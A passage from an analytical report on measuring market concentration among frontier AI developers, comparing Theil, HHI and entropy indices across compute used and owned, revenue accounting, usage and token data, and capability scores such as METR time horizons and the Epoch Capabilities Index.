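| SpaceXAI | 13.9% | 10.0% | 3.0× |

T rises from 0.048 to 0.058 and the HHI from 2,194 to 2,219, while exp(H) falls from 4.77 to 4.72. All three changes indicate slightly more concentration. Entry and exit cannot explain the increase, because the panel is the same in both years.

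The rise in T comes from SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers, not from the leaders pulling away. SpaceXAI tripled its compute, but its share fell because the others grew faster. The largest share fell slightly, from DeepMind's 28.7% to OpenAI's 28.4%, and so did the combined share of the top two. T for the other four developers fell from 0.040 to 0.024, mostly because Anthropic caught up.

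The rise in T is also too small to establish a trend with these data. Epoch AI derives its figures for OpenAI from the electrical capacity that the company disclosed, but it also ran a second model based on what OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing. The second model gives 506,000 H100e for 2024 instead of 384,000, and 1.64 million for 2025. With those figures, T falls over the year, from 0.073 to 0.053. Epoch AI has more confidence in the first model, for good reason, but both estimates are reasonable, and T rises or falls depending on which one is used. Even replacing the announcement's figure for SpaceXAI with the slightly different one in the documentation, 635,000, changes T by nearly a quarter of the year's rise.

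For 2023, the documentation gives an estimate only for OpenAI, of about 100,000 H100e. If the indices were calculated from whichever developers had data, T would rise from 0 in 2023 to 0.048 in 2024 and the HHI would fall from 10,000 to 2,194, but only because the panel grew from one developer to five. The dataset therefore supports two annual readings but not a time series.

The five developers' combined share of the world's AI compute probably grew by around two-fifths in 2025. Their combined compute grew about 4.2-fold while the world's stock roughly tripled, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An index of the five cannot measure this change, because it uses their shares of their own combined compute, which always add up to 1.

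The delay in publishing the estimates is also a problem for a quarterly warning. They describe 31 December 2025 and appeared more than eight months later. In early December 2026, the data files that Epoch AI (2026) offers for download were still dated September. The shares had certainly changed by then. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a reported cloud bill of $6.8 billion for all of 2025. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year.

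### Who owns the chips

The distribution of ownership is very different. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70%. All Chinese companies combined owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), citing the same research, reports that Microsoft had just under 3.5 million H100 equivalents, Amazon 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle a little over 1 million.

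Of the five largest chip owners, only Google and Meta are parents of developers in the panel. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips. Epoch AI credits rented compute to the cloud company that provides it, so the chips OpenAI uses count mainly toward the shares of Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and the chips Anthropic uses count mainly toward those of Amazon and Google.

Google was the world's largest owner of AI chips but probably only the second-largest user among developers, because DeepMind had only some of them. Epoch AI estimates that about 3.4 million of the 4.98 million H100e Google owned were installed and running. DeepMind had perhaps 46% of those, or 1.58 million. The rest served Google's other products, such as advertising and search, and outside cloud customers, including Anthropic.

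The indices can be calculated for ownership in two ways. The first keeps the five developers and credits each with what it or its parent company owns: 4.98 million for Google, 2.31 million for Meta, about 0.55 million for SpaceX, and almost nothing for OpenAI and Anthropic. The second uses the five largest owners, whether or not they have a leading AI lab.

| What the index counts, end of 2025 | Largest share | T | HHI | exp(H) |
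|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used by the five developers | OpenAI, 28% | 0.058 | 2,219 | 4.7 |
| Compute owned by the same five or their parents | Google, 63% | 0.774 | 4,948 | 2.3 |
| Compute owned by the five largest owners | Google, 35% | 0.114 | 2,441 | 4.5 |

For the same five developers, T is thirteen times as high for compute owned as for compute used. Much of the ownership value comes from including OpenAI and Anthropic, whose shares are zero. If they were left out as non-owners, T would be 0.263 and the HHI would stay the same. The HHI also depends on where the list ends. If the five largest owners' shares are calculated as fractions of the world total instead of their combined holdings, they contribute only about 1,240 points, and a long tail of small owners would add little.

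Ownership data are available by quarter, which is a large practical advantage. Epoch AI finds that the combined share of the five largest owners rose from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. It leaves out earlier quarters because it tracks Google's chips only from 2023, and less than a year of accumulated purchases gives unstable totals. The increase since 2024 is better evidence of rising concentration than anything in the developers' figures, and measuring it requires only a top-five share.

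The five owners' share depends on the world total. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected a double count of some of Oracle's chips under "Other", which had inflated that total by around 1 million H100e. An error of that size would lower the five owners' share from 71% to about 68% but would not change T for the five alone.

### Renting from rivals

Several developers rent from companies that compete with them. Anthropic uses Google-owned chips, and in 2025 Meta signed a $10 billion cloud contract with Google. In May 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that SpaceX had built for its own lab, and part of a second data center. It pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. Google has agreed to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's chips from October 2026 for $920 million a month.

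Colossus 1 has a capacity of about 280,000 H100e. If that amount moved from SpaceXAI to Anthropic with everything else as it was at the end of 2025, T for compute used would rise from 0.058 to 0.105. A single lease would nearly double the index without any chip changing owner, and an index of ownership would show nothing. (In practice SpaceX was building quickly enough that its lab still had around 1.1 million H100e by the middle of 2026.)

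It is hard to say which company gained power from this lease. Anthropic can train and run more models, but it now rents computing capacity from a competitor. It already depended on Amazon in a similar way before the deal. At the end of 2025, one Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100e of chips that Anthropic was using, two-fifths of Anthropic's estimated total. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst quoted in Network World, points to the large cloud companies' "ability to influence pricing, terms, and availability" when customers have nowhere else to go.

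### Compute spent on training

Owned and used compute are both capacities, while training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a particular model. It depends on how many chips a developer assigns to the training run, how long they operate and how efficiently.

A developer's total computing capacity is a poor guide to how much it uses for its largest training run. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, and its AI division had the equivalent of about 248,000 H100s at the end of that year. The largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released, used 32,000 H100s. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between inference (running finished models for users) and research and development. In 2024 a larger share went to research and development, but experiments used most of that share and final training runs used the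 rest.

Developers also differ in how they divide their compute between research and other uses. More than half of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training. In an index of research compute, Anthropic's share would probably be somewhat larger than its 19.4% of all compute used, and OpenAI's somewhat smaller than its 28.4%. Google publishes too little for a confident estimate of DeepMind's share.

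No one can compute an index of training compute for the current frontier, because developers no longer publish the necessary figures. Epoch AI has only limited data on closed models after early 2025. Researchers can estimate a company's fleet from its electricity supply, financial filings and data centers, but a single training run leaves little evidence outside the company. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) argues that the companies already know how much compute each model took and could publish the figures immediately.

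### Which quantity fits a worry about power

Used compute is the best of the three for an index of developers. A developer that could impose decisions on others through AI would do so with the models it can train and the number of copies it can run, and both depend on the chips it can direct today. Renting those chips instead of owning them makes little difference in the short run, because cloud contracts for AI chips often last several years. The industry analysts SemiAnalysis describe five years as typical. An index of owned compute would wrongly give OpenAI and Anthropic no weight.

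Ownership of compute belongs in a second series published beside the first, because it shows who could cut off a developer's access to compute and matters more as contracts come up for renewal. The absence of training compute data is a real loss, since such data might give the earliest sign that one developer was about to move far ahead in capability.

Deciding which chips count as used by a developer still takes some judgment. A sensible test is whether the developer could move the chips to another purpose. OpenAI could not do this with the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, and Epoch AI excludes them. But it includes the equivalent chips for Anthropic, roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for them. Including the Microsoft chips could increase OpenAI's compute by as much as a quarter, which would raise T to 0.083, a bigger change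 than the one between 2024 and 2025.

All of these series also combine compute used for research with compute used to serve customers. A developer that moved half its chips from answering users' questions to building a successor model might be about to gain a great deal of power, but its share of compute used would not change.

### Counting business ties

Another way to study concentration in compute is to count relationships between companies. In their supply-chain study, Cen and colleagues started with 36 model developers, searched the web month by month for news of their deals and partnerships, and used a language model to extract the relationships from more than 13,000 documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026. They measured concentration using only established ties between companies. A company's share is its number of ties divided by the total.

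| Part of the network | Companies | Top tenth's share of ties | HHI | Effective number, from HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 540 | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 360 | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 260 | 38.2 |
| Whole network | 3,677 | 80.0% | 200 | 51.0 |

Compute and hardware are the most concentrated part of the industry, which agrees with the common view that chips are its bottleneck. Cen and colleagues do not report entropy, but their figures imply an upper limit on T. Since exp(H) is never smaller than the effective number from the HHI, which is 18.4 for the 740 companies in compute and hardware, T can be at most ln(740 ÷ 18.4), or 3.7. That is 56% of its maximum. The limit is of very little use to a reader, since it far exceeds the 0.058 for five developers mainly because there are 740 companies.

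Each supply tie counts the same whether it is worth billions of dollars or almost nothing, so an effective number of 18.4 does not mean that the industry has the equivalent of eighteen equal suppliers of compute. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, is the most "upstream" supplier in the study but is not among the fifteen companies with the most supply ties. The data company Snowflake ranks seventh by number of ties, ahead of Meta. Cen and colleagues say that weighting companies by revenue would probably show higher concentration.

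Constant news coverage also raises a company's share. The study merges reports of the same kind of tie between the same two companies within a month, but counts the tie again if it reappears in a later month. Microsoft and OpenAI have an investment tie in 48 months, a partnership in 47 and a supply relationship in 39, so a single alliance can count more than a hundred times. Searching for the original 36 developers by name is also bound to produce a network in which those companies have many of the ties. The effective number of 27.6 for models may therefore partly reflect the search, though Cen and colleagues take the fact that it is below 36 as a sign that the network is concentrated and their coverage good.

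The study concludes that concentration has been rising even as more companies join the network. The network's Gini coefficient and the top tenth's share of ties fell during 2023 and have generally risen since. But the effective number from the HHI, the measure that antitrust agencies use, has trended upward since 2022, which means the network has become less concentrated on that measure. The two results are compatible if the network is gaining many minor companies, which would raise the Gini coefficient as the small entrants did in du Pisanie's example.

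## Measured shares of revenue and usage

Revenue figures reach the public much faster than estimates of compute. On 10 November 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) relayed a ten-day-old figure from Anthropic's latest securities filing, while Epoch AI's compute estimates were more than eight months old when they appeared. Anthropic's figure was a run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year. OpenAI's run rate also reaches the press every month or two, so a quarterly index of the two companies would be easy to compute, but they count revenue differently.

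### Gross and net revenue

In September 2026, several news outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $70 billion. A month later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. The figures differed because they counted revenue differently. The $70 billion figure was an estimate for investors who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic, and it counted sales through partners in full. The $50 billion figure followed OpenAI's own method.

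Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company. A developer that books the sale gross records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, while one that books it net records only the part it keeps. Anthropic books these sales gross, and OpenAI books some of its partner sales net. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the choice depends on whether the developer is the "principal" in the sale, meaning that it controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. US accounting rules allow both methods, and two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about which to use.

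*Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026) relays Reuters reporting that OpenAI has told investors and staff that gross booking inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it follows the accounting standards, and *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) confirms that it still books cloud sales gross in its public prospectus. Figures in the prospectus allow a rough conversion to net revenue. Amazon's and Google's clouds handled 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, up from 11% in 2023, and kept about 16 cents of each dollar they handled. Their cut came to roughly $351 million, or 7.7% of the year's revenue. This fits the estimate of a person familiar with Anthropic's finances, who told Axios that net booking would lower reported revenue by 6% to 10%.

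The table gives indices calculated for the two companies under three treatments, with 7.7% taken off Anthropic's run rate in the last row.

| Partner sales | Anthropic | OpenAI | T | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross for both | $81bn | $70bn | 0.003 | 5,027 |
| Each by its own method | $81bn | $50bn | 0.028 | 5,280 |
| Net for both | $75bn | $50bn | 0.020 | 5,200 |

T is about ten times as high in the second row as in the first. All three values are close to zero, but the gap of 0.026 is more than twice the change in T for compute during 2025. An analyst who used the gross figure for OpenAI one quarter and the net figure the next would report an increase in concentration caused entirely by the change in accounting.

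The first and third rows differ, even though each treats the companies alike, because partners keep much more of what customers spend on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's. OpenAI's net revenue is $20 billion, or 29%, lower than its gross revenue, while the difference for Anthropic is less than a tenth. Gross revenue measures how much customers spend on a developer's models, and net revenue measures how much money the developer has left to use. Net revenue is the better match for a series published beside compute, because Epoch AI's compute estimates likewise exclude the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers.

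Anthropic's figure is for the end of October, but the $70 billion figure is from September. The $50 billion figure is safer, because EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts OpenAI at the same level at the end of November as two months earlier, though it gives no source.

### Run rates and recorded revenue

Anthropic's run rate is the sum of two projections. According to a Reuters column quoted in Willison (2026), the first is the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage, multiplied by 13, and the second is a month of subscriptions, multiplied by 12. Anthropic cautions that the result is neither a forecast nor revenue under standard accounting rules, and that no outside party has verified it.

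For a fast-growing company, a run rate is higher than the revenue in its accounts. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Four such quarters would total $68 billion, well short of the $81 billion run rate. Using run rates therefore gives more weight to whichever developer is growing fastest. This is useful for early warning, but it also makes the index more sensitive to one exceptional month.

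Recorded revenue would be a sounder basis, and it may soon be available for both companies. Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November, shortly before its shares were due to start trading, and listed companies must publish quarterly accounts. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* cites a CNBC report that OpenAI has filed confidentially and will probably list in 2027. Until then, outsiders have recorded revenue only for Anthropic and must rely on press reports for OpenAI.

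### When the challenger overtakes

Revenue shares changed greatly in 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI at $30 billion at the end of 2025, of which Anthropic had $9 billion. By August 2026 the total was about $105 billion, with Anthropic at $65 billion and OpenAI at a little over $40 billion.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 70% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, and T was 0.082. By August, Anthropic had about 62% and T was 0.029. In between, T reached zero when the two companies' revenues were equal. T fell during most of the fastest revenue growth either company had achieved, because the smaller company was the one growing that fast. T began to rise only after Anthropic passed OpenAI, and it would not return to 0.082 until Anthropic had about 70%.

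The HHI has the same weakness, as does any index that ignores which developer holds which share. A challenger on its way to dominance at first makes the market look more equal. To detect the challenger's rise early, a quarterly report would need to list each developer's share, and how fast that share is changing, alongside the index.

### Google, Meta and the missing half

The compute panel covered five developers, but only two have usable revenue figures. Google sells access to its Gemini models through its cloud business, bundles them with subscriptions to other services and uses them in its search engine. If someone reads an AI summary and then clicks on an advertisement, Google earns money, but nobody can say how much of it is due to the model. AI revenue is even harder to separate out at Meta, which earns most of its revenue from advertising and uses AI largely to choose the posts and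 advertisements people see.

Google Cloud's total revenue would be a poor substitute because some of it comes from Anthropic's success. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google and Amazon both own stakes in Anthropic, supply its computing power and resell its models. SpaceX's revenue has a similar problem because it includes rent from Anthropic, which is unrelated to demand for SpaceX's own models.

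The omissions are large. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August, so OpenAI and Anthropic had only a little over half of it. (Some of the remainder goes to companies that build applications on other developers' models.)

Leaving out Google and Meta affects the index more than the accounting dispute does. If Google earned $80 billion a year from its models, T for the three companies would be 0.022 and the HHI 3,473. If it earned $10 billion, T would be 0.225 and the HHI 4,608. Both amounts are invented, and they are far apart because Google's accounts don't show how much its models earn. Meta could cause an even larger error. Adding it to the two-company panel with zero model revenue would raise T from 0.028 to 0.434, even though Meta clearly develops AI.

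Cen and colleagues guessed that revenue would be more concentrated than their count of business ties, which gave 27.6 effective model companies. These revenue data, though incomplete, support that guess. Anthropic and OpenAI, with $65 billion and $40 billion out of $200 billion, alone contribute about 1,456 points to the HHI, so the effective number of companies can be no higher than about seven, however the rest of the market is divided.

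### Published series for usage

Usage data cover more developers than revenue data do, including those whose AI revenue is combined with revenue from other businesses. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that the HHI for language-model services fell 54% in three years, to 2,086 in early 2026. More than nine-tenths of the fall came in the first two years, bringing the index to 2,290 by early 2025.

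OpenAI's decline accounts for the entire 2,472-point fall in the HHI. Its share went from 65% to 34%, which lowered the index by 3,069 points. The other developers' contribution rose from 333 points to 930, offsetting part of that drop. The four largest developers together still had 81% of the market, compared with about 95% at the start.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* concludes that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action is therefore less urgent. But the latest value still counts as highly concentrated under the 2023 merger guidelines. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency holdings, reports its results against both the 2010 and the 2023 guidelines, and two of its figures fall into different categories under the two sets. The market shares in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* are also uncertain, because it had no data on transaction volumes and estimated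 them from proxies.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* tracks Hugging Face downloads of open models, which anyone can run on their own machines. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI had between 40% and 60% of cumulative downloads. The HHI then fell, most steeply in early 2024, as international groups and unaffiliated users began to build on these models. Downloads are a weak measure of use, because a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people, and a hobbyist can download one and never run it.

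### Tokens and dollars

OpenRouter passes users' requests to hundreds of models from competing developers and counts the tokens used, which are the short pieces of text that models read and write and for which developers charge. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) analyzes 380 trillion tokens from January 2024 to April 2026, along with what users paid. Concentration across model makers on OpenRouter fell 26% measured by tokens but rose 72% measured by dollars.

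The two results are compatible because prices differ so much. A maker's share of dollars depends on both its share of tokens and how its price compares with the average. In the invented example below, three makers, A, B and C, at first charge the same price per token. Later, A loses a third of its share of tokens but charges ten times as much per token as B and C.

| | Tokens and dollars, before | Tokens, after | Dollars, after |
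|---|---|---|---|
| Maker A | 60% | 40% | 87% |
| Maker B | 20% | 30% | 6.5% |
| Maker C | 20% | 30% | 6.5% |
| HHI | 4,400 | 3,400 | 7,647 |
| T | 0.148 | 0.010 | 0.621 |

The HHI falls 23% when shares are measured in tokens and rises 74% when they are measured in dollars, close to the changes on OpenRouter. T changes in the same directions, but by much more.

Something like this has probably happened. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that open models grew to about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. The weekly share of Chinese open models rose from a low of 1.2% to nearly 30% in some weeks. Many of these models are cheap. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* lists an average price of $0.24 per million input tokens for Alibaba's Qwen models and more than $3 for Anthropic's. It also finds that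 the price of cheap models has been halving about every 13 months, while the price of the most advanced models has not fallen steadily. As that gap widens, spending becomes more concentrated even if nobody switches models.

Tokens also differ in how much work they represent. By April 2026, about half of OpenRouter's tokens came from agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. An agent often sends a model the same instructions repeatedly, and developers charge less for text the model has already processed. Borri and colleagues found that these repeated readings had grown to between two-fifths and half of all tokens. A developer whose models do a lot of this rereading can therefore have a large share of tokens without doing much that customers value.

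Dollars spent are a better measure of which models people rely on for work they consider important, while tokens better measure how widely each developer's models have spread. The dollar series matters more as a warning about power. Anyone who had only the token series would have been reassured while spending was becoming more concentrated.

Aubakirova and colleagues also publish token totals for the ten largest makers of open models over the year to November 2025. DeepSeek leads with 14.37 trillion tokens, or 43% of the ten makers' total, followed by Qwen with 5.59 trillion and Meta with 3.96 trillion. Calculated from these totals, T is 0.489, the HHI is 2,367 and the effective number by entropy is 6.1. The annual totals don't show how rapidly shares changed. Two DeepSeek models had more than half of open-model use in late 2024, but by late 2025 no single open model had more than a quarter.

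### Whom the data cover

Every source of usage data leaves out a large part of the world's AI use. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) compares several sources that cover businesses, including surveys by the investment firms Menlo Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz and payment records from the corporate card provider Ramp.

| Source | Who or what it covers | Who or what it misses |
|---|---|---|
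| OpenRouter | About 2% of the world's tokens, mostly from developers and experienced users | Chatbot apps and contracts made directly with AI developers |
| Ramp | Card and bill payments by more than 70,000 US businesses | Consumers, other countries and firms that don't use Ramp |
| Menlo Ventures | About 500 US business decision-makers in November 2025 | Consumers and other countries |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 100 executives at very large companies in January 2026 | Consumers and small firms |

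People choose OpenRouter partly because it makes switching easy. The average account uses more than five models, and 70% of users buy from at least two providers. A new model can gain share there within weeks, so the data probably overstate how open the wider market is to newcomers. This may help explain Akimitsu's low HHI of 1,150, which came from a single routing platform.

The largest gap in OpenRouter's coverage is Google. Borri and colleagues note that Google reported processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in 2026, and they estimate the world total at 5 to 7 quadrillion. That would give Google a share of 46% to 64%, which by itself would put the HHI above 2,000. Google would probably lead a worldwide token index, though it is missing from the revenue panel. Much of its volume presumably comes from features that nobody buys separately, such as AI summaries in search.

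Ramp's records show what firms paid, including employees' purchases that the head office may not know about. But a firm that buys Claude through Amazon pays Amazon, and a card record would probably not identify Anthropic. Since cloud companies handled nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, the records could miss a great deal of it.

Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI, which is another reason to treat their surveys with caution. Costa observes that the surveys differ in the direction these investments would suggest, though they also measure different things. Menlo reports shares of spending, with Anthropic ahead. Andreessen Horowitz reports the percentage of companies that use each developer's models in finished products, with OpenAI at 78% and Anthropic at 44%. Results from a separate panel of about 1,000 companies, which has no such investment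 tie, are closer to Andreessen Horowitz's. Adoption rates like these add up to more than 100%, so an index of shares cannot use them directly.

In Menlo's surveys, OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. The HHI was above even the 2010 threshold for a highly concentrated market in both years, whereas T for these three developers dropped from 0.329 to 0.036, which suggests that concentration almost disappeared. The three contribute 2,693 points to the HHI in 2023 and 2,770 in 2025. Other developers, with 31% and then 12% of spending, add at most 961 and 144 points, respectively. The full HHI was therefore between 2,693 and 3,654 in 2023 and between 2,770 and 2,914 in 2025, so it could have fallen by up to a quarter or risen slightly.

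The Theil index doesn't capture this because the three leaders' shares became more equal while their combined share of spending rose from 69% to 88%. The leaders compete more closely with each other, but customers have less choice outside those three.

### What these shares say about influence

A large share of revenue means many customers find a developer's models worth paying for. Whether the developer can impose terms on those customers depends on how easily they can leave.

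About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many contracts let these customers cut back or stop with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, less than its revenue for that quarter. It had also committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases. Two customers, which its prospectus does not name, each supplied 12% of its revenue in 2025. A developer in this position could have the largest share in the revenue index and still have less bargaining power than its biggest customers and suppliers.

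Few customers leave their provider. Costa cites Menlo's finding that only 11% of business teams changed provider in a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a provider they already used. But most large companies keep alternatives available. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 81% used models from three or more families, compared with 68% in a survey less than a year earlier. The bank JPMorgan built its internal AI system so that it could switch between outside models. A 40% share indicates less power when most of the customers already have a contract with a rival.

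A developer may have more influence in a narrower market. Menlo estimates that Anthropic had 54% of the roughly $4 billion that businesses spent on AI for software development in 2025. That share alone contributes 2,916 points to an HHI for coding tools. An index of all AI revenue would obscure this concentration and any power it gave Anthropic over the companies that build coding tools on its models.

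Besanson (2026) uses a formal model to examine this kind of power in *The Inference Bottleneck*. A developer sells application makers access to its AI models and also competes with them through its own application. It can give rivals slower service, steer users toward its own application, or reserve its best models for chosen partners. Giving rivals worse service wins users for the developer's application but loses some of the rivals' access fees. Discriminating is profitable when the new users are worth more than the lost fees, which is more likely when the developer's application has high margins and less likely when rivals can easily switch to another model. Besanson rates OpenAI and Google as having the strongest overall incentives to discriminate and finds an elevated risk for Anthropic in coding, but many of the inputs are judgments rather than measurements.

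Revenue shares would not reveal such conduct as it happened. A developer could slow a competitor's service without immediately changing its own share, and the competitor might be out of business by the time customers switched. Regulators would learn more by comparing the speed and features that different customers receive.

Revenue is more useful for predicting what a developer will be able to do next. You and Bye describe a feedback loop in which better models bring in revenue, which pays for the compute used to produce better models. Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly in 2026, and by November its commitments, nearly all for computing capacity, had reached $900.9 billion, about half due by the end of 2030. An increase in a developer's revenue share could therefore precede an increase in its share of compute by months or years. Revenue only partly determines compute, however, because investors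 also pay for it. By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion, more than four times its revenue for the first nine months of the year.

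## Whether capability can be divided into shares

Revenue and compute reinforce each other through model quality. An early warning most needs to cover quality, but quality is much harder to divide into shares than money or chips.

A quantity can be divided into shares only if it has a true zero, a point at which there is none of it, and adds up across holders. Without a true zero, "twice as much" has no meaning. Chips meet both conditions, since a developer can have none, and two developers with 100,000 each have 200,000 between them. The definition of entropy requires drawing a unit at random, which nobody can do with capability.

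### Test scores and chess ratings

The most familiar measures of capability are benchmarks, standard sets of test questions or tasks scored as a percentage. These scores have a zero, but they also have a ceiling of 100%. Suppose one developer's model scores 90% and another's scores 45%. Treating the scores as holdings gives a T of 0.057. A year later the models score 99% and 90%, and T is 0.001. By this measure concentration has almost disappeared, although the weaker model still fails ten times as often as the stronger one.

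Benchmarks may also lack a true zero, because a model that fails every question on a hard test may still be able to do a great deal. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) adds that a gain of a given size on a benchmark can represent almost any gain in real ability. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent of reliability may be all that matters, whereas a system that made scientific breakthroughs would be transformative even at a low success rate.

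Chess-style ratings avoid the ceiling. They come from contests between pairs of models, for example when users choose the better of two answers, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. Three models rated 1500, 1450 and 1400 give a T of about 0.0004. Because these ratings have no true zero, adding 1,000 points to each would leave all the predictions unchanged but cut T to about 0.0001.

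Converting the ratings to odds solves this problem. On the usual scale, a model's strength is proportional to 10 raised to the power of its rating divided by 400. The three strengths are in the ratio 1.78 to 1.33 to 1, which gives shares of 43%, 32% and 24%. T is about 0.027, nearly seventy times its previous value. As Lewis explains, this measure of strength has a real zero, which is a player who always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent.

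The odds that one model beats another are often a poor guide to how much better it is. A model whose answers were slightly but reliably better might win 999 contests out of 1,000. If strength is measured by winning odds, that model would hold 99.9% of the total strength in a panel of two, and the Theil index, T, would be 0.685 out of a possible 0.693. Developers' strengths also do not add up, just as two mediocre chess players cannot combine into a grandmaster.

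### Hours of work

The evaluation organisation METR measures capability in hours. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and find that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

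Time horizons are measured in hours, a scale with a true zero, but the horizons of different models cannot meaningfully be added together. Someone with two models that each have a ten-hour horizon can attempt two ten-hour tasks at once, but the pair does not amount to a model with a twenty-hour horizon, because both are likely to fail at the same difficult step.

It is also unclear whether equal numbers of hours represent equal amounts of capability. Lewis compares two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, with 719. If each minute represented the same amount of capability, the gain between them would be larger than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. He also finds that each extra six percentage points on METR's tasks roughly doubles the horizon. Two developers whose models pass 66% and 60% of the tasks would therefore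 have a T of 0.001 by pass rate and 0.057 by horizon, from the same test results.

Taking logarithms of the hours doesn't fully fix the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

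ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, shows that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual variation between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every developer's horizon changed by the same factor, the shares would stay the same. The choice of tasks is a bigger concern. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at an 80% success rate, extrapolated from METR's results, with data on work inside two companies. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

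### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method. Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which describes how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the published results together. Because benchmarks of different difficulty overlap, the method can compare models that never took the same test, and the scale has no ceiling.

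The scale has no true zero either. Adding 100 to every C and every D changes none of the differences between them, so the predicted scores stay the same. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it warns that absolute values are meaningless by themselves. An earlier version of the scale put GPT-5 at 2.7.

In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 on Epoch AI's index for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The previous record was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In October, the *Brief* had put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The table shows four ways to treat these scores as holdings. The last uses Epoch AI's observation, made when it launched the index, that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

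| Treatment of 174, 169 and 166 | Leader's share | T |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 34% | 0.0002 |
| Zero set at 130 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 37% | 0.003 |
| Zero set at 160 | 48% | 0.058 |
| Converted to time horizons | 55% | 0.105 |

T varies more than five-hundredfold across the rows, and the benchmark results don't show which row is right. An analyst could get almost any level of concentration by choosing where to set the zero.

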